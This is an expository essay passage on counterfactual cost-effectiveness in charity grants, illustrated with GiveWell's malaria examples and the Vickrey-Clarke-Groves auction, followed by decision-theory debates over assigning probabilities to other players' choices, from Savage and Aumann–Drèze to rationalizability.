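abrahamrowe (2025) argues in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* that, for people who advise donors, what the money would otherwise have funded can matter more than the project they recommend. Moving $100 from a project that produces 0.9 units of value per dollar to one that produces 1 gains 10 units, while moving it from a project that produces 0.1 to one that produces 0.8 gains 70, even though the money goes to a less effective project.

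### What other people give up

The $0.24m in the table is the funder's opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of its money. An impartial agent can treat other people's time the same way. If Tom would have spent Saturday repairing his sister's roof, the opportunity cost of his coming to the food bank is the roof repair. What Works Wellbeing's *Plugging the gaps* lists volunteers' time as an opportunity cost for a charity, even though the charity doesn't pay for it.

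An impartial agent counts direct harms as losses of welfare to the people who suffer them. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) assesses a programme that gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial drugs during the malaria season. It takes 1% off the programme's value for serious side effects and 4% for the possibility that the drugs delay children's immunity to malaria, which would leave them more vulnerable later.

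The agent must also avoid counting the same cost twice. If a volunteer gives up a shift that would have paid $60, the agent can count the $60 or what the volunteer would have bought with it, but not both.

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) has an example that shows how much the method of counting matters. A charity spends $5,000 on pills. This causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. GiveWell has used three methods for such cases at different times:

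| Method | Calculation | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's spending in full (2011) | $10,000 ÷ 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count the government's spending at half, because its alternative is half as effective (2014–16) | $7,500 ÷ 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's spending, and subtract the lives the government would have saved (from 2017) | $5,000 ÷ 750 | $6.67 |

Suppose the charity could instead save lives for $7 each through a project that nobody else responds to. Its $5,000 would save about 714 people. The pills save 750 more people than would otherwise have lived, so the charity should buy the pills. It would make the wrong choice if it compared $7 with $10 or $7.50. The $10 figure would suit someone who controlled both budgets and could spend the $10,000 elsewhere. Both adding the government's $5,000 to the cost and subtracting the 250 lives would give $13.33 per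 life, which counts the government's money twice.

The costs to other people can be large. GiveWell cites a study by Nonvignon and colleagues of seasonal malaria drugs in one region of Ghana, which put the cost of preventing a death at about $3,300 counting only the provider's costs, and about $9,900 including costs to the rest of society, such as donated resources and the time and expenses of the children's carers. But an hour of someone's time isn't always worth a full hour's wage. In its older models, GiveWell counted the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets at half its value, because it thought they would otherwise have used the time less productively.

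### Adjustments in practice

GiveWell's largest grant so far is $276m for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it approved in May 2026. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the money will buy 92 million nets but increase the number distributed by only about 46 million. The cost is therefore about $3 per net bought, but $6 per additional net.

GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about $115m on the campaigns whether or not it makes the grant. Without the grant, that money would pay for both nets and delivery, whereas with the grant it pays to deliver nets that the Against Malaria Foundation has bought. The grant therefore replaces nets the Global Fund would have bought, which the size of the Global Fund's budget alone would not show.

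GiveWell had good reason to think the Global Fund wouldn't pay for malaria nets across the whole of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The Global Fund gives no single country more than 10% of its malaria money, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. GiveWell estimated that without the grant, about 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have no mass distribution of nets between 2027 and 2029. A published rule like the 10% limit is a better basis for a forecast than an official's guess about next year's budget. But we can't predict from it how the Global Fund and other donors will behave once GiveWell is paying for about two-thirds of the campaigns, and GiveWell lists this among its main uncertainties.

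A grant's main effects are sometimes in places it doesn't directly fund. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* describes a December 2024 grant that included $46.1m for nets in four Nigerian states. The President's Malaria Initiative, a US government programme, supported campaigns in those four states and six others. GiveWell thought that without its help, the programme would lengthen the time between campaigns in all ten states rather than drop four of them. It therefore valued the grant for shortening that interval across the ten states from roughly 48–55 months to 40. For the whole grant, which also covered Chad, Zambia and parts of the Congo, GiveWell deducted 10–16% for displaced funding, depending on the location.

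These deductions can change quickly. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended another $9.6m to deliver nets in Ituri, one of the Congolese provinces covered by the 2024 grant. By then the United States, the Global Fund's largest donor, had cut foreign aid, and the Global Fund had reduced its own grants. Because other funders could afford less, GiveWell (2026) put the chance that one of them would pay for the delivery at 5% and lowered its deduction for funging from 15% in its earlier model to 4%. It also took off 1% for leverage.

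The deductions are often larger for seasonal malaria drugs. GiveWell estimated in 2024 that there was a 20% chance in the Nigerian state of Sokoto, and a 65% chance in Togo, that the Global Fund or the President's Malaria Initiative would otherwise fund the drugs. It valued a displaced Global Fund dollar at about 14% of a dollar spent on the drugs. If displaced money has the same relative value in both places, funging lowers the value of a grant by 0.2 × 0.86, or about 17%, in Sokoto and by 0.65 × 0.86, or about 56%, in Togo. GiveWell's overall estimates were 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. Togo's rate of funging would lower Sokoto's estimate from 30 to about 16, so other differences must explain the rest of the gap.

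All these probabilities are partly guesses. When a reader asked why GiveWell had chosen 20% instead of 5% or 80%, an employee agreed that the estimates were "necessarily subjective". GiveWell's 2024 report on seasonal malaria drugs shows how much the guesses can matter. GiveWell deducts 43% for funging in Burkina Faso, which leaves a value of 18 times cash. Its 25th to 75th percentile range for that deduction is 23% to 64%, which alone moves the result from 24 to 11 times cash.

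Charity Entrepreneurship (now called AIM), which helps people found new charities, also bases its estimates on counterfactual impact. A simplified formula on its website divides a project's total cost by its counterfactual impact, which can be the measured result after the project minus a baseline. The total cost may include money from other funders, so anyone using the formula has to watch for the double charge in the pill example. St. Jules told Manheim that Charity Entrepreneurship has also estimated how much good outside donors' money would have done if its new charities hadn't raised it. The organisation doesn't rely on these calculations alone because they are prone to error, as its *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains.

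### When the baseline is wrong

A baseline measured before a project starts may be a poor guide to what would have happened without it. If vaccination rates are already rising, comparing rates before and after a vaccination project credits the project with the whole rise. New Incentives is a charity that pays families in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, and GiveWell's model of it allowed for this problem by assuming that the unvaccinated population would shrink by 5% a year anyway. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell later used survey data to lower the figure to 2%, which raised its estimates of the charity's cost-effectiveness by 8–20%, depending on the state.

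GiveWell had made the opposite mistake with bednets. It had assumed that only 5–10% of children would have access to a net without a mass campaign. After looking at surveys and talking to experts, it estimated that 25–30% of young children would use nets from other sources, such as antenatal clinics. This lowered its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20–25%, but didn't change any of its grant decisions.

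Matching funds are a more familiar case. Suppose a company promises to match donations to an animal shelter, up to $50,000. A donor who gives $100 has an impact of only $100, not $200, if the company would have given the shelter the full $50,000 anyway or if other donors would have claimed the whole match without her. If her gift does bring in an extra $100, which the company would otherwise have spent on something 80% as valuable per dollar, her impact is $100 + $100 − $80 = $120.

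She may be able to find out which of these is true. If the company gave the shelter $50,000 last year even though donors gave only $30,000, the match probably isn't conditional. GiveWell advised in 2011 that a donor who shares the costs of a project with a major funder should ask whether that funder would pay for everything if she didn't contribute.

The actions of funders and governments reveal other errors. GiveWell has seen national malaria programmes reduce their applications to the Global Fund by the amount they expect from Malaria Consortium, a charity GiveWell supports. This is direct evidence of funging, in which one funder's money displaces another's. Another test is to check whether somebody else paid for projects that a funder almost supported. GiveWell found that other funders had paid for some of the bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but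 not funded. In 2018, it estimated that a distribution the foundation declined had only about a 40% chance of going unfunded.

These tests can mislead because the projects a funder rejected may differ from the ones it supported. For example, it may have turned down a project because it knew that someone else would pay. GiveWell also hasn't done many of these tests. In its 2025 progress report, it gave itself 5 out of 10 for investigating its effects on other funders. It had commissioned an outside review but postponed most of the other work while it dealt with the cuts to US aid.

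### Making a selfish agent pay

A selfish agent ignores losses that fall only on other people, even if she forecasts them well. But those people can set rules that make her pay for the losses she causes.

Suppose a town council has one market pitch to allocate. It is worth $10 a day to Anna and $7 a day to Ben. If the council gives the pitch free to whoever asks first, Anna will ask for it even on a day when it is worth only $1 to her, because she doesn't count the $7 it is worth to Ben.

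The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a system of payments that puts it there. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, everyone reports how much they value the possible results, and the organiser picks the result with the highest total reported value. Each person then pays:

Payment = (the highest total value the others could get without her) − (the total value the others get with her)

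Anna bids $10 and Ben bids $7, so Anna gets the pitch. Without her, Ben would have had the pitch, which is worth $7 to him. With her, he gets nothing, so she pays the $7 he loses. Ben pays nothing, because Anna gets the pitch whether or not he takes part. Anna's payment relies on the same counterfactual comparison as leverage and funging. If the council imagined Anna's absence but left Ben without a pitch, it would conclude that she had cost him nothing.

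After paying, Anna gains $10 − $7 = $3, which is how much more the pitch is worth to her than to Ben. If it were worth only $5 to her, she would lose $2 by outbidding him, so she would do better to let him have it. Even a selfish bidder therefore makes the choice that produces the highest total value.

The rule also makes it safe to bid honestly. Anna's bid determines whether she wins, but not how much she pays. If she bids $8 instead of $10, she still pays $7, and if she bids $6, she loses the pitch and misses out on a $3 gain. Ben could win by bidding $11, but he would then pay $10 for something worth $7 to him.

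Anna's $7 payment goes to the council, so it doesn't compensate Ben. It also doesn't measure his loss of welfare. If he is poor, he might bid only $7 for a pitch that would make more difference to his life than to Anna's. Anna and Ben can also cheat the council if Ben agrees to bid $0 in return for a share of Anna's savings.

If Anna is impartial, she should count Ben's loss only once. The $7 she pays is a loss to her and a gain to the council, so it cancels out if a dollar does as much good in either place. That leaves her benefit of 10 and Ben's loss of 7, for a net gain of 3. If she subtracted both the payment and Ben's loss but ignored the council's gain, she would get −4 and wrongly give up the pitch.

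Bidding honestly is Anna's best choice whatever Ben bids, so she doesn't need to forecast his bid. If the council charged the winner her own bid instead, Anna would want to bid only slightly more than Ben, so she would need to judge how likely he was to bid each amount.

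## Whether the axioms allow probabilities for other people's choices

Every calculation so far has needed a probability for what somebody else will do, such as Tom's 70% chance of joining if Ruth stays at home. Savage's theorem is the usual justification for assigning probabilities to one-off events like this. But Savage built his theory for uncertainty about things that don't react to the agent, and theorists disagree about whether it also covers other people's choices.

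### Measuring a probability with bets

A person's choice between bets on two horses shows which horse she thinks is more likely to win, but not how likely. To put a number on how likely she thinks rain is tomorrow, Anna, the baker, can compare winning $1 if it rains with winning $1 if a roulette wheel with 100 equal slots stops in one of the first 20. If she prefers the bet on rain, she tries 30 slots, and then 40. If she is indifferent at 40, her probability of rain is 0.4. Savage's axioms imply that the agent can divide the states as finely as she likes, so bets on the pieces can replace a wheel with known odds.

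The method assumes that Anna can consider a bet on any event, whether or not anyone offers it to her. Savage's agent has to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states, including many that no real option would produce. This causes no problem when the event is rain, because a bet on rain doesn't make rain any more likely.

### Bets that change the game

Now suppose Anna wants to work out her probability that Ben will park at the station. She has to imagine a third option besides the station and the square, where she sells no bread and wins $1 if Ben goes to the station. But if she actually had this option, Ben might expect her to take it and leave the station to him, so he would be more likely to go there. The bet would then measure how likely she thinks he is to choose the station when she has three options, rather than in the original game, where she has two.

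Aumann and Drèze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, argue that this undermines the standard construction of probabilities whenever the uncertainty is about an opponent's move. They argue that a side bet, in which the player keeps her usual options and gets an extra sum if her opponent makes a particular move, does not solve the problem. In their example, which comes from the game theorist Sergiu Hart, Rowena chooses top or bottom and Colin chooses left or right. Rowena's payoff is listed first.

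| Result | G1: no bets | G2: Rowena gets 8 extra if Colin plays left | G3: Colin also gets 8 extra if Rowena plays top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1, 1 | 9, 1 | 9, 9 |
| Top, right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Bottom, left | 0, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Bottom, right | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

In G1, both players do best at bottom right, so each can expect the other to aim for it. If side bets made no difference, the players would end up there in G2 and G3 as well. But in G3 both do best at top left, although Rowena gets nothing if she plays top and Colin plays right, while bottom guarantees her at least 7. This makes G3 a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, the players should choose bottom right in G1 and top left in G3.

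The bets don't affect what Rowena should do given her expectations. In all three games, top is better for her if she thinks the probability of left is above 7/8, because she collects the 8 whichever row she picks. But her expectations may change. In G1 she can be almost sure that Colin will play right, but in G3 she has a good reason to think he might play left.

Smaller bets would avoid the problem in this game. If each bet paid 1, top left would be worth only 2 to each player, and it overtakes bottom right only when the bets pay more than 6. But if top left had been worth 6.9 to begin with, a bet of 0.2 would have been enough for it to overtake bottom right. So whoever sets the stakes has to know something about how the players will react to them. Aumann and Drèze accept that side bets would work if everyone knew that nobody would play G3 differently from G1.

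They also reject the idea of hiding the bet from Colin. If he thinks Rowena might have a bet, the game has already changed. If he knows that she doesn't have one, then she doesn't, because nobody can know something false. This seems to overlook the possibility that Colin is sure there is no bet and is wrong, which an experimenter could easily arrange. But game theorists normally assume that the players know what game they are playing, so it would be odd to rest the theory on a measurement that works only if one of them is mistaken.

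### Aumann and Drèze's repair

Aumann and Drèze's own solution drops the imaginary bets and uses only Anna's real strategies and the outcomes of the game. They want probabilities that Anna can use to rank her strategies by expected utility, and they want her to treat a probability of 0.6 for Ben's move just as she would treat 0.6 on a roulette wheel.

They begin with her preferences among *hybrid lotteries*. In a hybrid lottery, a wheel determines whether Anna receives some outcome outright or plays the game with some particular strategy. One such lottery gives her an even chance of having the station to herself and an even chance of driving to the square and taking whatever results from Ben's choice. They make two assumptions:

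- Anna's preferences among hybrid lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- Her preferences are *monotonic*: if she prefers what lottery X gives her to what lottery Y gives her whatever Ben does, she prefers X to Y, and likewise for "finds at least as good".

By the theorem, there are then utilities for the outcomes and probabilities for Ben's strategies such that Anna always prefers the hybrid lottery with the higher expected utility.

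In the bakers' game, for example, the station is worth 1 to Anna if Ben is there and 6 if he isn't, and the square is worth 3 if Ben is at the station and 2 if he is at the square. Suppose she thinks driving to the station is exactly as good as getting the outcome worth 3 for certain. If q is her probability that Ben will be at the station, then 6 − 5q = 3, so q is 0.6.

The assumptions also determine the square's value to her. Suppose she rolls a die and drives to the station on a six and to the square otherwise. If Ben is at the station, her expected utility is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 3 = 2⅔. If he is at the square, it is 1/6 × 6 + 5/6 × 2 = 2⅔. Since the two are equal, monotonicity requires her to value rolling the die at 2⅔. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, its value is also one sixth of the station's value plus five sixths of the square's. With the station at 3, the square must be worth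 2.6. That is its expected utility when q is 0.6, so Anna has arrived at a probability for Ben's choice without considering a bet on it.

The general proof is similar. It represents each hybrid lottery by a list of utilities, one for each thing the opponent might do, so the station is (1, 6) and the square is (3, 2). The axioms imply that a lottery's value is a weighted sum of the utilities on its list, plus possibly a constant. Monotonicity makes it possible to choose nonnegative weights, and dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities.

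These probabilities may not be unique. If Ben can reach the station by the bridge or the tunnel, and his route doesn't affect Anna's payoffs, her preferences don't determine how to split the 0.6 between the two routes. This can also happen when all of his strategies matter to her. If he could park in any of four places, many different sets of four probabilities would usually add up to 1 and fit the values of her two strategies.

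All the sets of probabilities that fit Anna's preferences give any particular hybrid lottery the same expected utility, so she can use any of them to choose where to park. The published version, *Assessing strategic risk* (2009), presents this as a definition that also covers decisions about nature when the agent has a restricted set of options. But an observer may not be able to tell from Anna's preferences exactly what she believes about Ben, and the probabilities may no longer be right if her options change.

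Savage defined a person's preferences by what she would choose if she had only two acts to choose from. Aumann and Drèze also admit that this definition is a problem in games, because limiting Anna to two options changes the game, as does offering her a certain outcome instead of a morning's trading. They therefore take her preferences as given, and say they have no fully satisfactory way to define them by anything observable. They argue that nobody directly observes mass or energy either, and that physicists test theories about them by their observable effects. They add that people choose things because they prefer them, not the other way round.

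This is a large concession for an economist who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour. Anna gives up much less, because she can ask herself how good a guaranteed outcome would have to be to match a morning at the station.

Anna may have no answer, however. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, imagines Jane choosing between £10 for certain and a gamble that pays £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. She can't say which she prefers. If she were indifferent, adding a penny to the certain amount would make her prefer it, but she still can't choose when it is £10.01, even though she is sure that £10.01 is better than £10. Her preferences violate completeness, which Savage assumes, as do Aumann and Drèze. If Anna is similarly unable to compare the station with any outcome from 2.5 to 3.5, her preferences are consistent with any q from 0.5 to 0.7, and the axioms don't determine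 which she should use. Sugden doubts that this would make someone irrational, since her desires may not contain enough information to determine a choice.

### What states and outcomes may mention

Sugden also raised two more direct objections to applying Savage's theory to games, one of which anticipates Aumann and Drèze's difficulty. In Savage's theory, the description of an event can't refer to any act or to the set of available acts. But nobody can fully describe the event that Ben plays a certain strategy without describing the game, including what Anna can do. The problem is even clearer with response plans such as "Tom would join only if Ruth didn't help", which mentions both of Ruth's acts. Sugden notes that game theorists nevertheless treat opponents' strategies as events and appeal to Savage for support.

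The restriction matters because an extra option can reverse the ranking of the old ones. Suppose Anna's probability that Ben will go to the station is 0.6 when she has to sell bread, but 0.8 when he knows that she could also take the day off. The station is worth 3 and the square 2.6 in the first case, while the station is worth 2 and the square 2.8 in the second. So the option of a day off makes the square better than the station, even if she never takes the day off. In Savage's theory, her ranking of the station and the square can't depend on what else she could do. She can avoid the contradiction by treating "Ben goes to the station when I have to work" and "Ben goes to the station when I could take the day off" as different events, but these descriptions refer to her options.

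The other objection is to outcomes that refer to the choice problem. Savage's theory requires every assignment of outcomes to states to be an act, a requirement Broome calls the *rectangular field assumption*. The proof uses these acts to measure utilities. To find the utility of an outcome x, Savage looks for an event E such that getting x for certain is as good as an act that gives a better outcome if E happens and a worse one if it doesn't. If E has probability 0.7, the utility of x is 70% of the way from the utility of the worse outcome to that of the better one.

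To give a utility to the outcome "Tom stays away because Ruth helped", Savage would need an act that produces it in every state, including those in which Tom joins whatever Ruth does. No such act makes sense. The same problem affects "winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400", an outcome someone might use to defend the usual choices in Allais's problem. It can't result from a choice in which nobody offered the $2,400. According to Sugden, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms need their own version of the rectangular field assumption, so using them instead doesn't avoid the problem. He concludes that a theorist can't both include everything that matters to a person in the outcomes and rely on Savage's theorem to give those outcomes utilities.

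These objections succeed against applying Savage's theory literally to games. Aumann and Drèze's version avoids the objection about events, because it concerns a single game and Anna never has to compare acts across games. It also makes the objection about outcomes less serious. Ruth has to imagine receiving each outcome of the actual game outright, but she doesn't have to combine it with a state in which it couldn't happen. She can imagine a Saturday on which she helps and Tom therefore stays at home, and compare it with other Saturdays.

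### Mariotti's impossibility result

Game theorists often assume that each player satisfies Savage's axioms and that this is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality*, the economist Marco Mariotti (1995) shows that two of the less controversial axioms, dominance and ordering (which requires a complete and transitive ranking of acts), are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. He thinks the incompatibility comes from a more basic conflict between strategic rationality and the whole framework of acts and states. Aumann and Drèze quote his conclusion that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision theory".

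Anna's reversal when she could take a holiday illustrates one way a fixed ranking of acts can conflict with sensible play, though it isn't Mariotti's proof. An impossibility result doesn't show which of the conflicting principles to reject. In *Decisions in games*, Mariotti (1997) doubted that Savage's axioms could justify assigning probabilities in games, and argued that other foundations for game theory were at least as convincing.

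Ordering and a form of dominance are consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Epstein (1997), in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*, treats each player's strategies as acts and the opponent's strategies as states. He drops Savage's sure-thing principle but keeps complete and transitive preferences and a weak form of monotonicity. He shows that when everyone's rationality in this sense is common knowledge, players can choose exactly the strategies that survive an adapted version of a familiar procedure, repeatedly deleting strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Mariotti's contradiction must therefore depend on the further principles of game theory that he adds, or on a stronger reading of the axioms than Epstein's.

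In 1982, Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had taken the opposite view to Mariotti. As Aumann and Drèze describe it, they thought a player faces an ordinary one-person decision, and should use psychology to form probabilities and then maximise expected value. This is close to what St. Jules told Manheim. Aumann and Drèze's theorem gives this view a better foundation than Savage's does, if the agent can rank the hybrid lotteries. The theorem still doesn't determine which probabilities are reasonable.

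### Starting from beliefs instead of bets

Savage infers an agent's beliefs from her preferences, whereas the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler start with beliefs and infer utilities. In their *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game* (2001; journal version 2003), a player has a ranking of her strategies for every possible probability distribution over the opponent's strategies. Anna can form these rankings without a bet on Ben, by asking herself where she would park if she were sure he would be at the station, if she thought there was an even chance, and so on.

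Gilboa and Schmeidler give conditions under which all of these rankings follow expected utility, calculated from a single table with one utility for each combination of strategies. These utilities can reflect anything about getting a result in this particular game that affects the player's wellbeing. For example, Ruth's dislike of keeping Tom away can lower the utilities in the cells where she does so. Nobody has to assign that outcome to a state where it makes no sense, so Sugden's objection about outcomes doesn't arise.

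Their central condition is the *diversity axiom*, which requires that for any strict ranking of up to four of the player's strategies, she has that ranking under some belief. Perea (2025) points out in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity* that the axiom excludes many natural cases.

The bakers' game becomes one of them if Anna can also park at the school, where she gets 2.8 whatever Ben does. The table shows how her expected utilities change as her probability that Ben will be at the station rises.

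| Probability that Ben is at the station | Station | Square | School | Station minus square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | −2 |

Three places can be ranked in six ways, but only four of these rankings occur here. For example, Anna never ranks the school last, because the station is better than the school only when the probability is below 0.64, and the square is better than the school only when it is above 0.8. Plotted against the probability, the three columns are straight lines, which cross at most three times and so give at most four strict rankings. The diversity axiom requires all six, so a player with three strategies always violates it if her opponent has only two. Yet Anna is maximising expected utility, and each of her three options is best under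 some belief.

Perea replaces diversity with two axioms based on the idea that *preference intensity*, the strength of a preference between two strategies, changes linearly with the player's belief. In the last column of the table, Anna's preference for the station over the square falls by 1.5 with each 0.25 rise in the probability, from 4 at probability 0 to −2 at probability 1.

Linearity rules out some behaviour that isn't obviously foolish. Suppose Anna would choose the station if she were sure of Ben's choice, whichever it was, but would choose the square if she thought his two options were equally likely, because she hates arriving at the station not knowing whether he will be there. If her preferences were linear, the station's advantage over the square when Ben's options are equally likely would be the average of its advantages in the two certain cases. Both of those are positive,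 so she would still choose the station. Perea proves that if no strategy is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), his full set of axioms holds for exactly the preferences that expected utility can represent.

Using the same framework of rankings for every belief, Perea's *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* (2025) shows that an agent can violate expected utility and still keep to her plans and care only about consequences.

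This approach suits an agent like Anna well, since it is usually easier to say what she would do if she expected Ben at the station than what an imaginary lottery is worth to her. But it assumes that she has a probability for Ben's choice and doesn't show that she must have one. Alfredo Di Tillio's *Subjective Expected Utility in Games* is closer to Savage's original aim. It includes the players' strategies in the states, and derives from preferences both that each player maximises expected utility and that each believes the others do.

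### Beliefs about moves that had no chance

A player can also be left without probabilities in the middle of a game, when another player makes a move he was certain she wouldn't make. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi 2022) discusses such a game. The first player, here called Carla, can stop, which gives her and the second player, Dan, 2 each. If she continues, they each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. Carla gets 3 and Dan 1 if both choose B, Carla gets 1 and Dan 3 if both choose S, and they get nothing if they choose differently.

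Suppose Carla expects Dan to choose S. She can get at most 1 by continuing, so she stops. Dan would choose S because he thinks that Carla would also choose S if she continued. But he is certain that she will stop, so his probability that she would choose S after continuing is

P(continues and chooses S) / P(continues) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Before the game starts, expected utility theory also makes him indifferent between planning B and planning S, since he is sure he will never need either plan. An ordinary bet can't reveal what he thinks, because Carla stops and nobody finds out who would have won it.

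Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, provides axioms for agents who have definite beliefs even after events they were virtually certain wouldn't happen. His example is a car manufacturer in the early 2000s deciding whether to research battery cars, fuel-cell cars or neither. The firm is virtually certain that neither technology will work. It would turn down any research that would lose money if the technology failed, however large the profit if it succeeded. Siniscalchi calls events like the technology's success *implausible*. Expected utility theory gives such events a probability of zero, so they can't affect any choice. In Siniscalchi's theory they can still decide between options that are otherwise equal, so the firm would research batteries if a subsidy covered the whole cost.

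To make this precise, he replaces the firm's beliefs with sequences of probabilities. Each sequence assigns a positive probability to every event the firm might learn about, and converges to the firm's beliefs, both now and after each such event. The firm prefers one plan to another if, along every such sequence, the plan's expected utility is eventually higher. Suppose research gains the firm 1,000 if batteries work and loses it 1 if they don't. With a 1% chance of success, the research would be worth about 9, but with a chance of 1 in 10,000 it would be worth about −0.9. As the chance shrinks towards zero, the value falls below zero and stays there, so the firm does nothing. If the firm loses nothing when research fails, the value stays positive however small the chance becomes.

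The firm can sometimes compare two events that both have a probability of zero. Suppose it believes that if fuel cells worked, batteries certainly would too, but that if batteries worked, fuel cells would have only a 50% chance. Then, in the limit of every sequence, batteries are twice as likely to work as fuel cells, so with equal profits and a full subsidy, the firm prefers to research batteries. If it instead believes that each technology would work only if the other didn't, batteries are far more likely to work in some sequences and fuel cells in others, so it can't rank the two projects.

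Like Jane with her extra penny, the firm may be unable to rank them even if the profit from batteries doubles, though it would prefer the doubled profit to the original one. So Siniscalchi has to give up the complete ranking that expected utility requires, and part of the continuity axiom. He keeps independence and proves that, in a precise sense, his theory is the smallest departure from expected utility that still makes it possible to identify the agent's beliefs after implausible events.

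In his 2022 paper, Siniscalchi used the same kind of preferences to design an experiment that could reveal Dan's belief. Each player reports what she plans to do in every situation and bets on the others' plans. The experimenter picks one player at random to play the game and carries out the other players' reported plans himself. The chosen player is equally likely to get her payoff from the game, her winnings from the bet, or a small bonus for acting as she reported. The other players get a fixed amount. Carla's report includes what she would do if she continued, but a bet on her choosing S after continuing still pays nothing if she reports that she will stop. Dan has a reason to bet honestly only because, on Siniscalchi's theory, he takes seriously the remote possibility that she will report a plan to continue.

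Siniscalchi proves that the experiment leaves the players' good strategies unchanged if they have the same beliefs about each other's reports as they would have about each other's moves in the original game. Aumann and Drèze's example casts doubt on this condition. The bets in G2 and G3 didn't change Rowena's best reply to any given belief either, but they gave her a reason to expect Colin to play differently. Siniscalchi's experimenter can make such a shift less likely by keeping the stakes low, but would still be assuming that the players' beliefs stay the same.

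## Forming beliefs about what others will do

Anna may be able to assign a probability to each of Ben's choices, but expected utility theory places almost no limits on which probabilities she assigns, and her best act often depends on them.

Suppose Anna and Ben each set a price for their loaves before opening, without seeing the other's price. Both know this payoff table, which covers everything they care about. Anna's payoff is listed first.

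| | Ben: high | Ben: medium | Ben: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: high | 6, 6 | 2, 8 | 0, 5 |
| Anna: medium | 8, 2 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Anna: low | 5, 0 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A high price is never best for Anna, because a medium price earns more whatever Ben does. A medium price earns her 3 more than a low one if Ben sets a high price, and 1 less otherwise. So she should choose medium if she thinks Ben is more than 25% likely to set a high price, and low if she thinks he is less likely than that.

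### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) treated a player's probabilities for the others' moves as a matter of evidence. According to Isaac Levi's summary in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they held that no principle of Bayesian rationality dictates these probabilities. Whether Ben maximises expected utility and what he wants are both empirical questions. If Anna hears that he priced high on 40 of 100 mornings in the last town where he traded, she has good reason to put the chance of a high price near 40% and choose medium.

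If Ben has heard something similar about Anna, he chooses medium too. They earn 4 each. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, since either would have earned 5 by choosing a low price instead. Kadane and Larkey accepted that rational players can reach outcomes that aren't equilibria. They also thought that some of game theory's main distinctions, such as whether there are two players or many, matter little on this view. Whether the game is played once or repeatedly matters more, presumably because repetition gives a player evidence.

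John Harsanyi (1982) replied in the same journal that rejecting game theory's solution concepts, such as Nash equilibrium, means ignoring the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. These concepts are meant to describe how such players would act. If Anna knows that Ben is rational, she knows he won't price high, so she should choose low. Harsanyi added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

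The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kadane and Larkey wanted Anna to use all her evidence, and evidence that Ben is rational is evidence about what he will do. They can still disagree with Harsanyi about how often she has such evidence and how much it helps her predict Ben's choice. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), they complained that researchers often confuse claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do. Anna needs advice on setting her own price, but she also needs to forecast Ben's, and a theory of what he ought to do gives a good forecast only if he does it.

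Roth and Schoumaker (1983) revisited the dispute and added some empirical results. *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (Rothkopf, 1983) discussed bidding in particular. It proposed models in which competitors respond partly to a rational analysis of their situation and partly to other things, which seems a sensible description of most rivals.

*Elicitation for games* (Kadane, Levi and colleagues, 2011) argues that eliciting a player's probabilities for an opponent's moves is exactly the same task as eliciting any other probabilities, provided one allows for states that depend on acts. The tasks are not exactly the same if Aumann and Drèze are right about bets that change the game.

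### If everyone is rational

Two economists independently worked out how much Anna can infer from Harsanyi's piece of information, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumes that each player treats the others' choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that everyone satisfies Savage's axioms. He calls the strategies consistent with both assumptions *rationalisable*. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, reached the same idea.

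*Rationalizability and correlated equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) defines rationalisable strategies for two players. A strategy is justifiable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalisable if it can be justified by a belief that gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves justifiable by beliefs meeting the same condition, and so on without end.

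In the pricing game, this means crossing out strategies in rounds:

1. No belief about the other baker makes a high price a best reply, so a rational baker won't choose it. Cross out "high" for both.
2. Among the remaining prices, low earns 5 against medium and 2 against low, while medium earns 4 and 1. Cross out "medium" for both.

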